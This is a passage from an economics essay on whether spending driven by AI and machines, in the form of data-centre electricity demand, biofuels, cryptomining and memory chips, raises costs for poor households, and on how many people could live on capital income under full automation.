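Higher prices helped people who had grain to sell. A family that grows 1,000 kilograms of maize and eats 600 can sell the other 400 at the higher price. A neighbouring family that grows 400 and needs 600 has to pay more for the other 200, even though it farms too. In Song's notation, $E - s$ is positive for the first family and negative for the second.

Roberts and Schlenker estimate that the American biofuel requirement costs the world's food consumers $155 billion a year, most of which goes to producers. Much of the money moves from countries that import food, including most developing countries, to countries that export it. According to IFP, higher incomes for American farmers are the only originally promised benefit that the policy has delivered.

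### Biofuel rules in 2026

The US biofuel requirement is now larger than ever. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets it at 26.8 billion credits for 2026 and 27.0 billion for 2027, each representing roughly a gallon of ethanol, according to its *Detailed Fact Sheet* (2026). The final rule, EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), still allows 15 billion gallons of conventional biofuel a year to count toward the requirement, although the agency expects supply to fall short and other biofuels to make up the difference. Most of the growth is in diesel made from vegetable oil and animal fat. Biofuel already accounts for more than half of the soybean oil used in the United States, according to AgriNews' *EPA rule bolsters biofuel growth* (2026).

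Maize prices still appear to be higher because of ethanol. IFP cites a 2013 review by EPA economists that found each billion gallons of required ethanol raises the price of maize by 2 to 3 per cent. At 15 billion gallons, that comes to 30 to 45 per cent. IFP also cites more recent estimates of 30 per cent for maize and 20 per cent for soybeans. These figures are close to what Roberts and Schlenker found, but they don't measure how many people eat less because of higher prices.

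Much of the current argument over biofuels in the United States is about the cost of petrol. *Renewable Fuel Standard puts more pressure on prices at the pump* (Millard, 2026) reports an official estimate that the programme will cost consumers around $20 billion a year in 2026 and 2027. *Governors Move to Petition EPA for RFS Waiver* (AgWired, 2026) reports that the governors of Louisiana and Alabama asked in November for a partial waiver for 2027.

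### Cars as competitors for food

The biofuel boom supports one premise of the argument about AI, that spending on behalf of machines can make food more expensive. The boom raised food prices even though it used only a small share of the world's crops and world grain production was growing. But the people who went hungry had not lost their wages to machines, so the boom doesn't show what happens when food prices are high and wages collapse at the same time.

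The biofuel case also differs from Korinek's model, in which machines can buy resources for themselves. Car owners bought the fuel and benefited from it, so rich people were outbidding poor people, as often happens.

Demand from cars also had a limit, which demand from AI might not have. Few American cars and petrol stations can handle fuel with more than 15 per cent ethanol, and most petrol already contains about 10 per cent, so distillers could not keep taking a larger share of the maize crop. In *Biofuels and the Food Price Crisis* (2008), Elliott calculated that making 15 billion gallons of ethanol would take roughly 40 per cent of American maize. IFP put the actual share at 36 per cent in 2022.

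Governments had created much of the demand for biofuels, so they could also have reduced it. When food prices jumped again in 2022, several G7 leaders suggested suspending biofuel requirements, but the United States, Canada and France refused. IFP attributes the policy's survival in America to its popularity in farm states that matter in elections. Landowners who profit from AI's demand for land and energy would have a similar reason to defend that demand. But unlike the rioters in Haiti and Cameroon, who could not vote in American elections, many of the people priced out by AI could vote in the same elections as the landowners.

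## Are data centres already outbidding households and farms?

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, already compete with households for electricity. In the eastern United States they add very roughly $10 a month to an ordinary household's bill. They need far less land than fuel crops do, and little water compared with national use, though one large site can strain a small town's supply.

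### How a forecast becomes a household bill

The best evidence comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the power grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM runs a market for electricity and separate auctions for capacity, which is a power station owner's promise to be available when demand is highest. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, explains how the auctions work. PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year, normally three years ahead, and adds a reserve. It accepts offers until it has enough capacity and pays every accepted plant the same price. The companies that supply homes and businesses pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to their customers.

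Because everyone pays the same price, a little extra demand can cost existing customers a lot. Suppose a region needs 100,000 megawatts (MW), plants offer exactly that much for $50 or less per MW per day, and the next 5,000 MW costs $300. At $50, capacity costs $1.8 billion a year. If data centres add 5,000 MW of demand, the price rises to $300 for everyone and the total rises to $11.5 billion. If costs are split in proportion to demand, data centres pay about $0.5 billion. Everyone else pays almost $11 billion, six times as much as before, for the same capacity. Nearly all the extra money goes to owners of plants that were already running.

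Something similar has happened in PJM, where the capacity price rose from $28.92 per MW per day for the year that began in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next. Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, estimates in its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) that existing and expected data centres account for $29.4 billion of capacity charges over four auctions, or 46 per cent of the total.

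| Year of delivery | Price per MW per day | Data centres in the forecast | Cost due to data centres | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 7,927 MW | $9.3bn | $14.7bn |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 11,993 MW | $7.3bn | $16.1bn |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 17,071 MW | $6.5bn | $16.4bn |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 21,470 MW | $6.3bn | $16.4bn |

The costs for 2025/26 come from RTO Insider, a trade publication, and those for 2026/27 were calculated by subtraction from the monitor's totals. In the table, the cost due to data centres falls even though their demand nearly triples, probably because a price cap has applied since the 2026/27 auction. Utility Dive reported PJM's estimate that the price in that auction would have been nearly $389 without the cap. The cap has saved customers money, but it doesn't add generating capacity. The latest auction, whose results PJM (2026) announced in July,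 fell 6,831 MW short of PJM's reliability standard. PJM says this means smaller reserves and more risk, but not necessarily blackouts.

Customers as a group also pay less than the last column suggests. Some suppliers own power stations or have signed long contracts, so the auction price doesn't affect all of their costs.

### Paying for data centres that may never open

Much of this money is for data centres that do not exist yet. Of the $6.5 billion in the 2027/28 auction, about $6.2 billion was for unbuilt centres that could open in time, according to Utility Dive. Some probably won't open. Developers often ask several power companies for a connection before choosing a site, and RTO Insider says most current requests may never receive power. James Burke, the chief executive of the power company Vistra, said in November that speculation by developers had inflated connection queues across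 the country, especially in Texas (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*).

That month, the market monitor and consumer advocates from several states asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

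High prices would be easier to defend if they brought new power stations, but the latest auction secured only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades. Besides the permit delays and equipment shortages described earlier, Lahvis and colleagues blame the auction, which guarantees a price for just one year, while a power station has to earn money for decades. Investors don't know how many data centres will arrive or what the auction rules will be in later years. For a few years, then, PJM's power supply is much like the field in the earlier example, and its owners collect scarcity rent, although the supply, unlike land, should eventually grow.

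Unlike the monitor, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) mainly blame PJM's auction design and the way PJM models supply and demand. In *Full of Cold Air*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, they reconstruct the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in it cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

Both explanations could be right. In the example above, the price would return to $50 if the data centres left or if PJM discovered that it had overestimated the region's needs by 5,000 MW. Removing either cause would reverse the whole increase, so it makes no sense to add their effects together. Data centres were also what changed, since PJM had run capacity auctions for years without prices like these.

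### What households pay

In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour (MWh), about 50% more than a year earlier. Monitoring Analytics calculates that it would have cost $103.40 without data centres' effect on capacity charges. An American household uses around 10.5 MWh a year, so the $11.11 difference comes to about $117 a year.

A second calculation gives a similar result. News From The States quotes an estimate that higher capacity prices have added $220 to $320 a year to the average household electricity bill in Pennsylvania. If data centres caused 46 per cent of that increase, the same share as for capacity charges overall, they added about $100 to $150 a year.

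The true figure could be higher, because the $11.11 leaves out the costs of electricity itself and of power lines. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centres have raised those costs too. The omitted costs could be large, as the cost of electricity itself rose by $23 per MWh over the year, much more than capacity did. But January accounts for a lot of this increase, with energy costs of $155 per MWh compared with $48 in June, which suggests that winter weather mattered more than data centres. Total electricity use in PJM grew by only 2.5 per cent.

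Average electricity bills in New Jersey rose by 17 to 20 per cent in 2025. Lahvis and colleagues attribute part of this to capacity prices, which reach customers there directly because the state relies on PJM's markets for its power. Households elsewhere in PJM may be better protected if their power company owns its plants.

### When a new customer lowers everyone's rates

A data centre can also make electricity cheaper for its neighbours. Power lines and plants cost much the same however much people use them, so an extra customer can share the expense. If $F$ is a utility's fixed cost, $Q$ the amount of electricity it sells and $v$ the cost of fuel per MWh, the average rate is

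$$r = v + \frac{F}{Q}$$

Suppose a utility's fixed costs are $60 million a year, its fuel costs $40 per MWh and its customers use a million MWh a year. The rate is $100 per MWh. A data centre that uses another 200,000 MWh a year lowers the rate to $90 if the existing lines and plants can supply it. If the utility has to spend an extra $20 million a year on new ones, the rate rises to about $107. If fuel costs per MWh stay the same, the rate falls as long as the new equipment costs less than $60 per extra MWh, which is the fixed cost per MWh before the data centre arrives.

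If the utility builds the new equipment and the data centre later closes, the remaining customers owe $80 million a year between them and the rate goes up to $120. Rules about who carries this risk therefore matter, as well as rules about who pays at first.

*Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (Wiser, 2025), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory presentation, summarises the evidence as "it could go either way". *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, likewise argues that rising rates have several causes. It notes that large rate increases have sometimes come with falling demand, and that the Berkeley laboratory found similar results everywhere except in the PJM region. It also cites Georgia Tech research which found that rates rose slightly, on average, after a group of American counties got their first data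 centres.

Comparisons between places can make data centres look less harmful than they are, because developers tend to build where rates are low and utilities have spare capacity. High rates can also drive customers away, so rates could rise as demand falls even if extra demand benefited no one. Still, the PJM exception is what we would expect from the formula. New demand helps other customers where a utility has spare capacity and a regulator sets rates according to its costs, but hurts them where supply is tight and an auction sets everyone's price at the cost of the last plant needed.

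### The cryptocurrency miners of upstate New York

The ideal way to measure how a data centre affects electricity bills would be to switch it on and off while everything else stayed the same. Cryptocurrency mining comes close to that experiment. A Bitcoin mine is a warehouse of computers that compete to solve mathematical puzzles to earn new Bitcoin, and it is worth running more of them when Bitcoin is expensive.

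Benetton, Compiani and Morse (2023), in *When cryptomining comes to town*, study New York State outside New York City and Long Island, where they searched local news and found mines in 15 communities. They use the price of Bitcoin much as Roberts and Schlenker used harvests. A family's need for light and heating does not depend on the price of Bitcoin, so when that price rises and electricity follows, the miners are the likely reason.

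One study found that a doubling of the Bitcoin price raised the local wholesale price of electricity by about a tenth. Households hardly reduced their use in response. A 10 per cent price rise cut household use by 0.7 per cent in the simplest estimate and by up to 2.8 per cent in others. When a household cuts its use so little, its bill rises by nearly as much as the price.

Mining cost the average household an extra $88 a year and the average small business $168. The household increase was around 7 per cent of a typical New York electricity bill, which was about $107 a month. Across the region, households paid $204 million more and small businesses $92 million more. Local governments gained almost $40 million in revenue, about 14 per cent of what their residents and small businesses lost. Electricity producers made at least $62 million in extra profit, under the paper's assumptions.

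In the city of Plattsburgh, electricity use by businesses rose by almost 150 per cent in January 2018, when Bitcoin peaked, while business use in the neighbouring town of Peru followed its usual seasonal pattern. Plattsburgh had to buy extra power at higher prices, and Bitcoin miners added nearly $10 to the average household's bill that month. The city council then stopped new mining for 18 months.

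That winter was also particularly cold, and cold weather makes electricity expensive with or without miners. Benetton and colleagues adjust for temperature in several ways and get broadly similar estimates of how households respond to prices. But the Bitcoin price is the same across the whole region, and its huge rise and fall around 2018 must account for much of the result. I trust the direction of the effect more than the exact $88.

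According to the paper, the same mechanism would apply to data centres. But the balance of gains could differ, because a data centre may pay more local tax than a mine and is much more expensive to move.

### When the price can't rise

Where the price of electricity is fixed, new demand can't push it up, but other users may have to go without. In China, provinces set prices and change them only every few years, and until a ban in 2021 the country hosted most of the world's cryptocurrency mining. Benetton and colleagues found that after miners arrived in inland cities, investment in buildings and equipment fell by 19 per cent a year, wages by 10 per cent and local economic output by 8 per cent, compared with similar cities without mines. They think mining crowded out other businesses that needed the power.

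These are very large effects for a few warehouses of computers. The authors call them plausible but say they apply only to the sort of city that miners chose. Cities that welcomed miners might already have been in decline, although the authors checked that the two groups had been following similar trends. If the estimates are even half right, they suggest that machines can also lower wages without doing anybody's job. The miners' computers used electricity that a factory might have used to employ people.

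In 2023, Nammo, a Norwegian ammunition manufacturer two hours north of Oslo, wanted to expand to supply the war in Ukraine, but a data centre for TikTok had taken the area's spare electricity. Nammo's chief executive complained that the company's growth was "challenged by the storage of cat videos". The local utility served customers in the order they applied, so Nammo was left without the extra power even though it might well have been able to outbid TikTok.

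### Farmland

A developer who wants a particular field can nearly always outbid a farmer for it. Suppose a data centre and its computers cost $20 million per MW, and the site needs two acres per MW. Paying $100,000 an acre would add 1 per cent to the cost of the project. The average acre of American cropland is worth a little over $6,000, so no crop could justify a matching offer. A farmer who owns the field can become rich by selling it, but a tenant farmer gets nothing and has to find land elsewhere.

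Data centres need very little farmland. At two acres per MW, all the data centres in PJM's forecast for 2028/29 would occupy about 17,000 hectares, equal to about 0.001% of the world's cropland. North America has lost that much cropland every six days, on average, since 2001.

Generating the electricity could take much more land than the data centres do. If they ran at full power all year, they would use about 188 terawatt-hours. Supplying that from solar farms, at the American yields given earlier, would take around 440,000 hectares of panels, 25 times the area of the sites. That is only about 1 per cent of the cropland that once fed America's horses and mules. In practice, most of PJM's capacity comes from gas, nuclear and coal.

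So data centres can change a farming county without affecting the price of bread, unless demand for power keeps doubling for many years.

### Water

Data centres turn almost all their electricity into heat, and many get rid of it by evaporating water. Each MWh of heat evaporates about 1.5 cubic metres of water. A 100 MW data centre that relied entirely on evaporation would use about 1.3 million cubic metres a year, about the same as 3,000 American homes. In a town of 5,000 homes with one small reservoir, that could lead to water restrictions for everybody else in a dry summer.

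Farms use far more water. The same amount would irrigate about 260 hectares of a crop that needs half a metre of water in a season. If every data centre in PJM's forecast were cooled this way, they would use as much water as 56,000 hectares of irrigated crops, which is about a quarter of one per cent of the irrigated land in the United States. Whether this caused a shortage would depend on where the data centres were.

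Engineers can also cool computers with air or by recirculating water in a closed loop. These methods save water but usually use more electricity, so a town that protects its reservoir this way may slightly increase demand for power.

### Memory chips

Competition for memory chips has also affected ordinary buyers, with prices rising steeply in 2025 and 2026. AI servers need large amounts of memory, and manufacturers used capacity for them that could have supplied phones and laptops. Micron, one of the three companies that make most of the world's memory, announced in December 2025 that it would close its consumer business, Crucial, to concentrate on larger customers.

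Memory chips are less essential than food, and this shortage ought to ease within a few years because manufacturers can build more factories. Poor people can still suffer from it in the meantime. If the memory in a cheap phone goes from $20 to $60 and makers pass on the full increase, the price of a $100 phone rises by 40 per cent, while that of a $1,000 phone with three times as much memory rises by 12 per cent. In countries where people receive wages and transfers by phone, a phone is close to a necessity.

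### Voters and regulators respond

In November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in 10 states. According to the news site Capital B, the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents elsewhere complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

A local ban on data centres protects a town's land and water better than it protects residents from higher electricity bills. All of PJM shares one capacity auction, so a data centre that moves to the next county can raise the price just as much. Benetton and colleagues make a similar point about cryptomining, and add that a town with a ban also gives up the tax revenue.

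Other rules let data centres connect but try to make them pay. New York's regulators approved special electricity rates for cryptocurrency miners in 2018. New Jersey passed a law in 2026 that, according to Lahvis and colleagues, will begin to make data centres carry more of the costs and risks they create. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres.

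Bowring says companies can't keep this promise under PJM's current rules. A company could pay for every wire and substation it uses and still raise the capacity price for everyone else. He wants data centres to arrange their own power supply. Those that can't would buy capacity in a separate auction, with 15-year contracts. In the earlier example, the data centres would pay $300 for their 5,000 MW and everyone else would go back to paying $50.

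That would remove the largest cost the monitor has measured, but data centres would still compete with other buyers for gas and turbines. A separate auction would also need to stop them from contracting with cheap existing plants, because otherwise households would have to rely on new ones.

PJM has proposed something weaker, a one-off auction to buy extra capacity to cover the shortfall. The plan's success depends on states protecting their households from the cost, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*. PJM is also working on rules that would let large new customers connect sooner if they agree to cut their use when power is short. These rules could help a great deal, because capacity costs depend on peak demand. A data centre that could shut down for the few dozen hours of the year when power is shortest would need little new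 capacity.

### How far is this from a threat to subsistence?

The woman in the earlier example earns $12,000 a year and needs $9,000 to stay alive. If she uses as much electricity as an average household and pays the full increase, her costs rise as follows.

| Increase in electricity costs | Per year | Share of her cost of subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mining in upstate New York | $88 | 1.0% |
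| Data centres' effect on PJM capacity charges, early 2026 | $117 | 1.3% |
| The whole rise in PJM wholesale costs in a year, from any cause | $403 | 4.5% |

She can afford even the last of these. The wholesale price would have to rise from $114.50 to about $400 per MWh, and stay there, to use up her spare $3,000. New solar farms and gas plants can supply power for far less, so the price could stay that high only if something stopped people from building them for years. If her rent and food costs doubled instead, she would pay $7,000 more.

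Her neighbour with $9,000 and no savings can't afford any of them. An extra $117 is about what he needs to live on for five days, and he would have to heat less or eat less to pay it. Help with electricity bills would cover it at little cost to the state.

People in poorer countries use much less electricity and don't pay PJM's prices, but data centres could still affect them through the worldwide shortage of gas turbines. A utility in Nigeria or Bangladesh that needs a turbine has to join the same queue as the data centres' suppliers, and its customers have less money to pay for it. Nobody knows how many homes will wait longer for reliable power as a result.

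Most households in the PJM grid region can afford another $10 a month for electricity because they still have wages or pensions. Someone with neither could not have paid the bill even before the increase.

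## How many people could live on capital if labour lost its value?

If wages fell to almost nothing and there were no transfers, people would have to live on income from what they own. In countries with good survey data, only about one person in ten today receives at least $3 a day (the World Bank's poverty line) from capital. Perhaps half of all adults own enough wealth to produce that income in principle, but many of them have it tied up in the home they live in. Full automation would probably raise the income from each dollar of wealth, but people who own nothing would not benefit from that.

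### Income from capital today

Milanovic and Ranaldi (2026) give the most detailed count in *Capitalization of the World*, using household surveys from 51 countries with a combined 4.6 billion people. They count only cash that clearly comes from ownership: interest, dividends, rents, and payments from individual and private pension funds. They divide each household's capital income equally among its members and convert it to 2020 dollars at market exchange rates. They treat anything under $100 a year, or 27 cents a day, as trivial.

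By this measure, 58 per cent of people had no capital income in 2020, and another 15 per cent had only a trivial amount. Someone at the 75th percentile received $122 a year, and someone at the 99th received $16,326. Interpolating between these two points gives the rough figure of one person in ten receiving at least $3 a day. It also suggests that fewer than one in fifty received at least $9,000 a year, the cost of subsistence for the woman in the earlier example.

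Milanovic and Ranaldi also used GDP per person and income inequality to estimate the share of people who receive less than $100 a year from capital in 29 other populous countries. They conclude that the share is 79 per cent of the 6.9 billion people in all 80 countries. This is less certain than the 73 per cent they found in the surveys, because their formula explains under half of the variation between countries. A second version of the formula gives 82 per cent. In an earlier essay, Milanovic (2025) put the figure at 85 per cent, assuming that 95 per cent of people in the countries without data had no capital income.

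The share of people in the surveyed countries who received more than $100 a year in capital income rose from 12 per cent in 2000 to 27 per cent in 2020.

| Country | Average capital income per person, 2020 | Under $100 a year, 2000 | Under $100 a year, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $425 | 97% | 51% |
| India | $34 | 98% | 97% |
| Brazil | $51 | 95% | 96% |
| Germany | $2,231 | 44% | 59% |
| United Kingdom | $2,808 | 65% | 74% |
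| United States | $4,582 | 58% | 55% |
| All surveyed countries | $774 | 88% | 73% |

Nearly all of the improvement happened in China. It has about 31 per cent of the people in the surveyed countries, so its progress accounts for some 14 of the 15 percentage points. In Germany and Britain the share of people with little or no capital income rose, probably in part because interest rates fell. The same €5,000 in a German bank account earns €150 a year at 3 per cent interest and nothing at zero.

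The surveys also miss some things that help people survive. Milanovic and Ranaldi leave out income from self-employment, because nobody can reliably separate what a person earns from work from what they earn from their land or tools. They also leave out the rent that homeowners save, because the data are poor. A farmer who eats her own rice and owns her house can therefore count as having no capital income, though she is much safer than a landless labourer, as the Bengal famine showed.

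The surveys also miss a lot of capital income. The average of $774 is about a tenth of world GDP per person, whereas *World Inequality Report 2026* (Gómez-Carrera, Chancel and colleagues, 2025) puts capital's share of world output at 47 per cent, up from 39 per cent in 1980. Companies keep some of the difference as profits or use it to replace worn-out equipment, and rich people under-report their income. Milanovic and Ranaldi try several corrections, which raise the share of capital income going to the top 1 per cent of people from just over half to around three quarters. But these corrections scale up the capital income that people reported or add billionaires, so people who reported none are still counted as having none.

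### What people own

Another way to answer the question is to start from wealth and work out what it could earn. The average adult in the poorer half of the world owns €6,500 after debts, according to Gómez-Carrera and colleagues, who count homes, land and pension funds as well as savings and shares. It takes €29,200 to leave the poorer half and €265,600 to enter the richest tenth. (The web version of the chapter, World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality*, prints the first two amounts in dollars and the third as 65,600.)

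Bloomberg Government's *World’s Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) converts the €6,500 to $7,550. At 5 per cent, that yields $378 a year, or $1.03 a day. If the amount really were $6,500, it would yield $325 a year, or 89 cents a day. The wealth $K^*$ that someone needs in order to spend $C$ a year forever at a return $r$ is

$$K^* = \frac{C}{r}$$

so $3 a day takes $1,095/0.05 = $21,900, nearly three times what this adult has. The original figure in euros allows for differences in prices between countries. A conversion to dollars that did the same might give around $9,500, which is still less than half of what is needed.

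A return of 5 per cent is reasonable for a small saver. The average return on all wealth is capital's share of income divided by the ratio of wealth to income. If capital earns 40 per cent of income after depreciation, and the world's wealth is about six times its yearly income, the average return is 6.7 per cent. People with little money usually earn less than that.

UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* finds that just over 41 per cent of adults had less than $10,000 in wealth in 2025, down from almost 75 per cent in 2000. Another 41 per cent have between $10,000 and $100,000, according to The Daily Upside's *rich getting richer fuels demand for advisors*. The $21,900 threshold is near the bottom of that range, so probably about half of adults own less than that. The wealth thresholds in the *World Inequality Report* suggest slightly fewer. UBS covers 56 markets with over 92 per cent of the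 world's wealth, and the people it leaves out are probably poorer than average.

Someone who needs $9,000 a year would have to own $180,000. The median adult owns that much in only six of the markets UBS ranks: Luxembourg, Belgium, Australia, New Zealand, Denmark and Hong Kong. The median American owns $68,998, which would yield about $3,450 a year. Average wealth in the US is ten times the median because a few people own so much. *What the world learned from the American century* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that median wealth fell in most of the 56 markets while average wealth rose.

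### Why the two counts differ

The survey test is much easier to pass than the wealth test, since $2,000 in the bank at 5 per cent is enough to earn $100 a year. Yet about four in five people fail the survey test and only around half fail the wealth test, mainly because most of what poorer people own doesn't pay them cash. A family with a $30,000 house and no savings passes the wealth test but fails the survey test. They would have somewhere to live but could buy food only by selling the house or letting rooms in it.

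Pension savings also count differently. A 40-year-old worker with $50,000 in a pension fund has $50,000 of wealth, but a survey may show no capital income for them until the fund starts paying out. The surveys also include children, while the wealth figures cover only adults. In countries without full records, researchers estimate part of the wealth from patterns elsewhere.

The number of people who could live on their capital after losing all wages lies between the results of the wealth test and the survey test. The wealth test counts a house's value as money its owner could spend on food, and the survey test ignores the rent the house saves.

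### If capital earned everything

Under full automation, capital could earn nearly all income instead of about 40 per cent. If total wealth and income stayed the same, the average return on wealth would be 2.5 times as high, so a 5 per cent return would become 12.5 per cent. With a starting share of 47 per cent, the return would be 2.1 times as high. The table shows what this would mean for the average adult in the poorer half, and how much the result depends on other factors.

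| Assumptions | What $7,550 provides per day, at today's prices | Wealth needed for $3 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% return | $1.03 | $21,900 |
| 12.5% return | $2.59 | $8,760 |
| 12.5%, but half the wealth is a home that earns nothing | $1.29 | $17,520 |
| 12.5%, but food and rent cost twice as much | $1.29 | $17,520 |
| 12.5%, but the cost of living rises 5% a year | $1.55 | $14,600 |
| 12.5%, and the assets grow tenfold in value | $25.90 | $876 |

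If the cost of living rises at an annual rate $g$, the owner has to reinvest part of the return to keep up, and the wealth needed becomes $C/(r-g)$. An annual rise of 7.5 per cent would bring the wealth needed back to $21,900 and cancel the benefit of the higher return. Land rents could plausibly rise that fast in an economy that doubled every few years.

The last row is by far the best, but a bigger economy alone would not produce it. If growth comes from new machines that other people pay for, someone with $7,550 of old investments earns only 12.5 per cent on them. Her assets grow tenfold only if she reinvests the returns for many years, which she can't do while living on them, or if what she already owns happens to become much more valuable.

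People just below the threshold also face a trap, because they have to sell some of what they own each year. Someone who starts with $K_0$ and spends $C$ a year has, after $t$ years,

$$K_t = K^* + (K_0 - K^*)(1+r)^t$$

At a return of 12.5 per cent, $K^*$ is $8,760 for a person who spends $3 a day. Someone who starts with $7,550 runs out of money in about 17 years, while someone who starts with $10,000 has about $21,800 after 20 years and keeps getting richer. At 5 per cent, $7,550 would last about nine years and $10,000 about thirteen.

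These calculations assume that everyone in the poorer half owns the average for that half, but many own almost nothing. Even in the United States, about a quarter of people have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation (Trammell and Patel, 2025). A return 2.5 times as high would still earn them nothing.

### Homes, pensions and state funds

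The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate. Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is a particularly poor investment for an automated future. Most of its price pays for an ageing building and for being near other people, neither of which helps to make robots or computer chips. The land itself may be worth little. For comparison, the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

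A fall in house prices would be most dangerous for people with mortgages. Suppose a couple own a $200,000 house and owe $150,000 on it, so they appear in the statistics as having $50,000. If jobs disappear and the house is worth only $120,000, they owe $30,000 more than they could sell it for. Without wages they also can't make the monthly payments, so they may lose the house as well as their savings.

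An owner without a mortgage is much safer, because a house provides shelter whatever its price. With no rent to pay, the woman in the example would need only $5,000 a year. She could get that from $100,000 of other investments at a 5 per cent return, or from $40,000 at 12.5 per cent.

The wealth figures already include funded pensions, but many state pensions are transfers that today's workers pay for through taxes on their wages. The money for these pensions would shrink along with wages unless governments taxed something else.

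Governments own wealth too, and one could treat each citizen as owning a share of it. Gómez-Carrera and colleagues put net public wealth at 80 to 90 per cent of a year's world income. Average income is about €14,000, so this comes to roughly €12,000 per person, almost twice what the average adult in the poorer half owns privately. A 5 per cent return on it would pay each person about €1.60 a day.

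Many governments have little or nothing to share out. Net public wealth is 240 per cent of national income in East Asia, close to zero in Europe and in South and Southeast Asia, and minus 14 per cent in North America and Oceania, where governments owe more than they own. Much public wealth also consists of roads, schools and offices, which pay no dividends. Norway is a rare exception, with an oil fund that holds more than $300,000 for each resident; 5 per cent of that each year would be at least $15,000. Yet 40 per cent of Norwegians have little or no capital income in the survey figures, because the fund belongs to the state.

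### Would inequality grow without limit?

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated unless governments redistribute it or something like a war destroys it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an automated future. While workers were the bottleneck, each extra factory lowered the return on capital and raised wages, which limited how far inequality could grow. Once machines can run the factories, owners can keep reinvesting their profits without lowering their returns or raising wages.

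Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in public companies it is probably well over 0.9, because the richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of them and the poorer half own 1 per cent. If nearly all income came from capital, and everyone saved the same proportion and earned the same return, they suggest income inequality might settle at about 0.95. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

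Trammell and Patel expect wealth inequality to keep rising, because rich people tend to save more and earn higher returns. The rich can invest in private companies, which now hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000. Small savers can seldom buy into these companies during their fastest growth. AI could help small savers by giving them better advice or pooling their money more cheaply, but Trammell and Patel doubt that this would close the gap completely.

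Gómez-Carrera and colleagues find that the wealth of the poorer half of the world has grown by about 3.4 per cent a year since 1995, slightly faster than that of the richest tenth. Billionaires' wealth grew by 8 per cent a year. At those rates, the poorer half's wealth would grow 2.7-fold in thirty years and billionaires' wealth tenfold. But people in the poorer half did much of their saving out of wages, which they could no longer do if wages collapsed.

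Even inequality on this scale would not by itself make anyone hungry. A family living on modest investments would be in trouble only if richer families wanted the land it lives on, for themselves or for their machines.

The prospects for poor countries are more worrying. They have been catching up with rich countries by importing equipment for their cheap labour to use. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would end this catch-up, because cheap labour would no longer attract investment. Countries' incomes would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. Natural resources could help a few poor countries, but they earn only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries. Even if India's government wanted to help families without capital income, it would therefore have few rich Indians to tax.

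### Albrecht's reply

Albrecht, who answered the comparison with horses, replied in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income a lot but doubts that the share would reach 100 per cent. It would do so only if people were no better than machines at anything, even in relative terms, or if capital kept growing faster than labour income forever.

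As in Korinek and Suh's model, investors stop adding machines once the return no longer covers both the machines' loss of value and the reward savers want for waiting. Albrecht argues that rapid progress speeds up that loss by making last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want 3 per cent, a new machine has to earn at least 33 per cent a year. If returns ever fall below that, Albrecht thinks capital's share of income might settle at 60, 70 or 80 per cent, and people could still earn the rest by working.

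This would help workers but hurt small savers. In his basic model, people keep investing until the return, after allowing for lost value, falls to the 3 to 5 per cent that savers demand, which is no better than today's return. The 12.5 per cent in the table would therefore be temporary, and the adult with $7,550 would end up with about $1 a day from capital again. She would have to rely on wages, and a labour share of 20 to 40 per cent is a poor guide to what a particular person could earn. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, the labour share approaches zero, although total wages never fall below their old level.

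The two sides also disagree about taxes. Trammell and Patel say a steep global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht objects that savers would invest less, leaving workers with less equipment and lower wages. Trammell and Patel agree that the tax would slow growth, and expect owners to move their capital to countries that don't charge it. But Albrecht's objection weakens as wages fall, because someone who earns almost nothing from work has little to lose from lower wages and may gain a lot from what the tax pays for.

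### Is a small share of a huge economy enough?

Barnett is more hopeful about ordinary owners. He works with Besiroglu and Erdil at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible. In *Life after work* (2025), the three argue that "owning even small amounts of capital will likely be sufficient" for a comfortable retirement. They call a tenfold rise in output a very conservative estimate of what full automation could bring.

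A typical American could live on capital if returns rose and their assets kept pace with a much larger economy. At a 5 per cent return, the median wealth of $68,998 yields $3,450 a year. At 12.5 per cent it yields about $8,600, slightly less than the woman in the example needs. If those assets also kept their share of an economy ten times as large, they would yield about $86,000, which would leave a lot of room for falling house prices, bad investments or expensive food.

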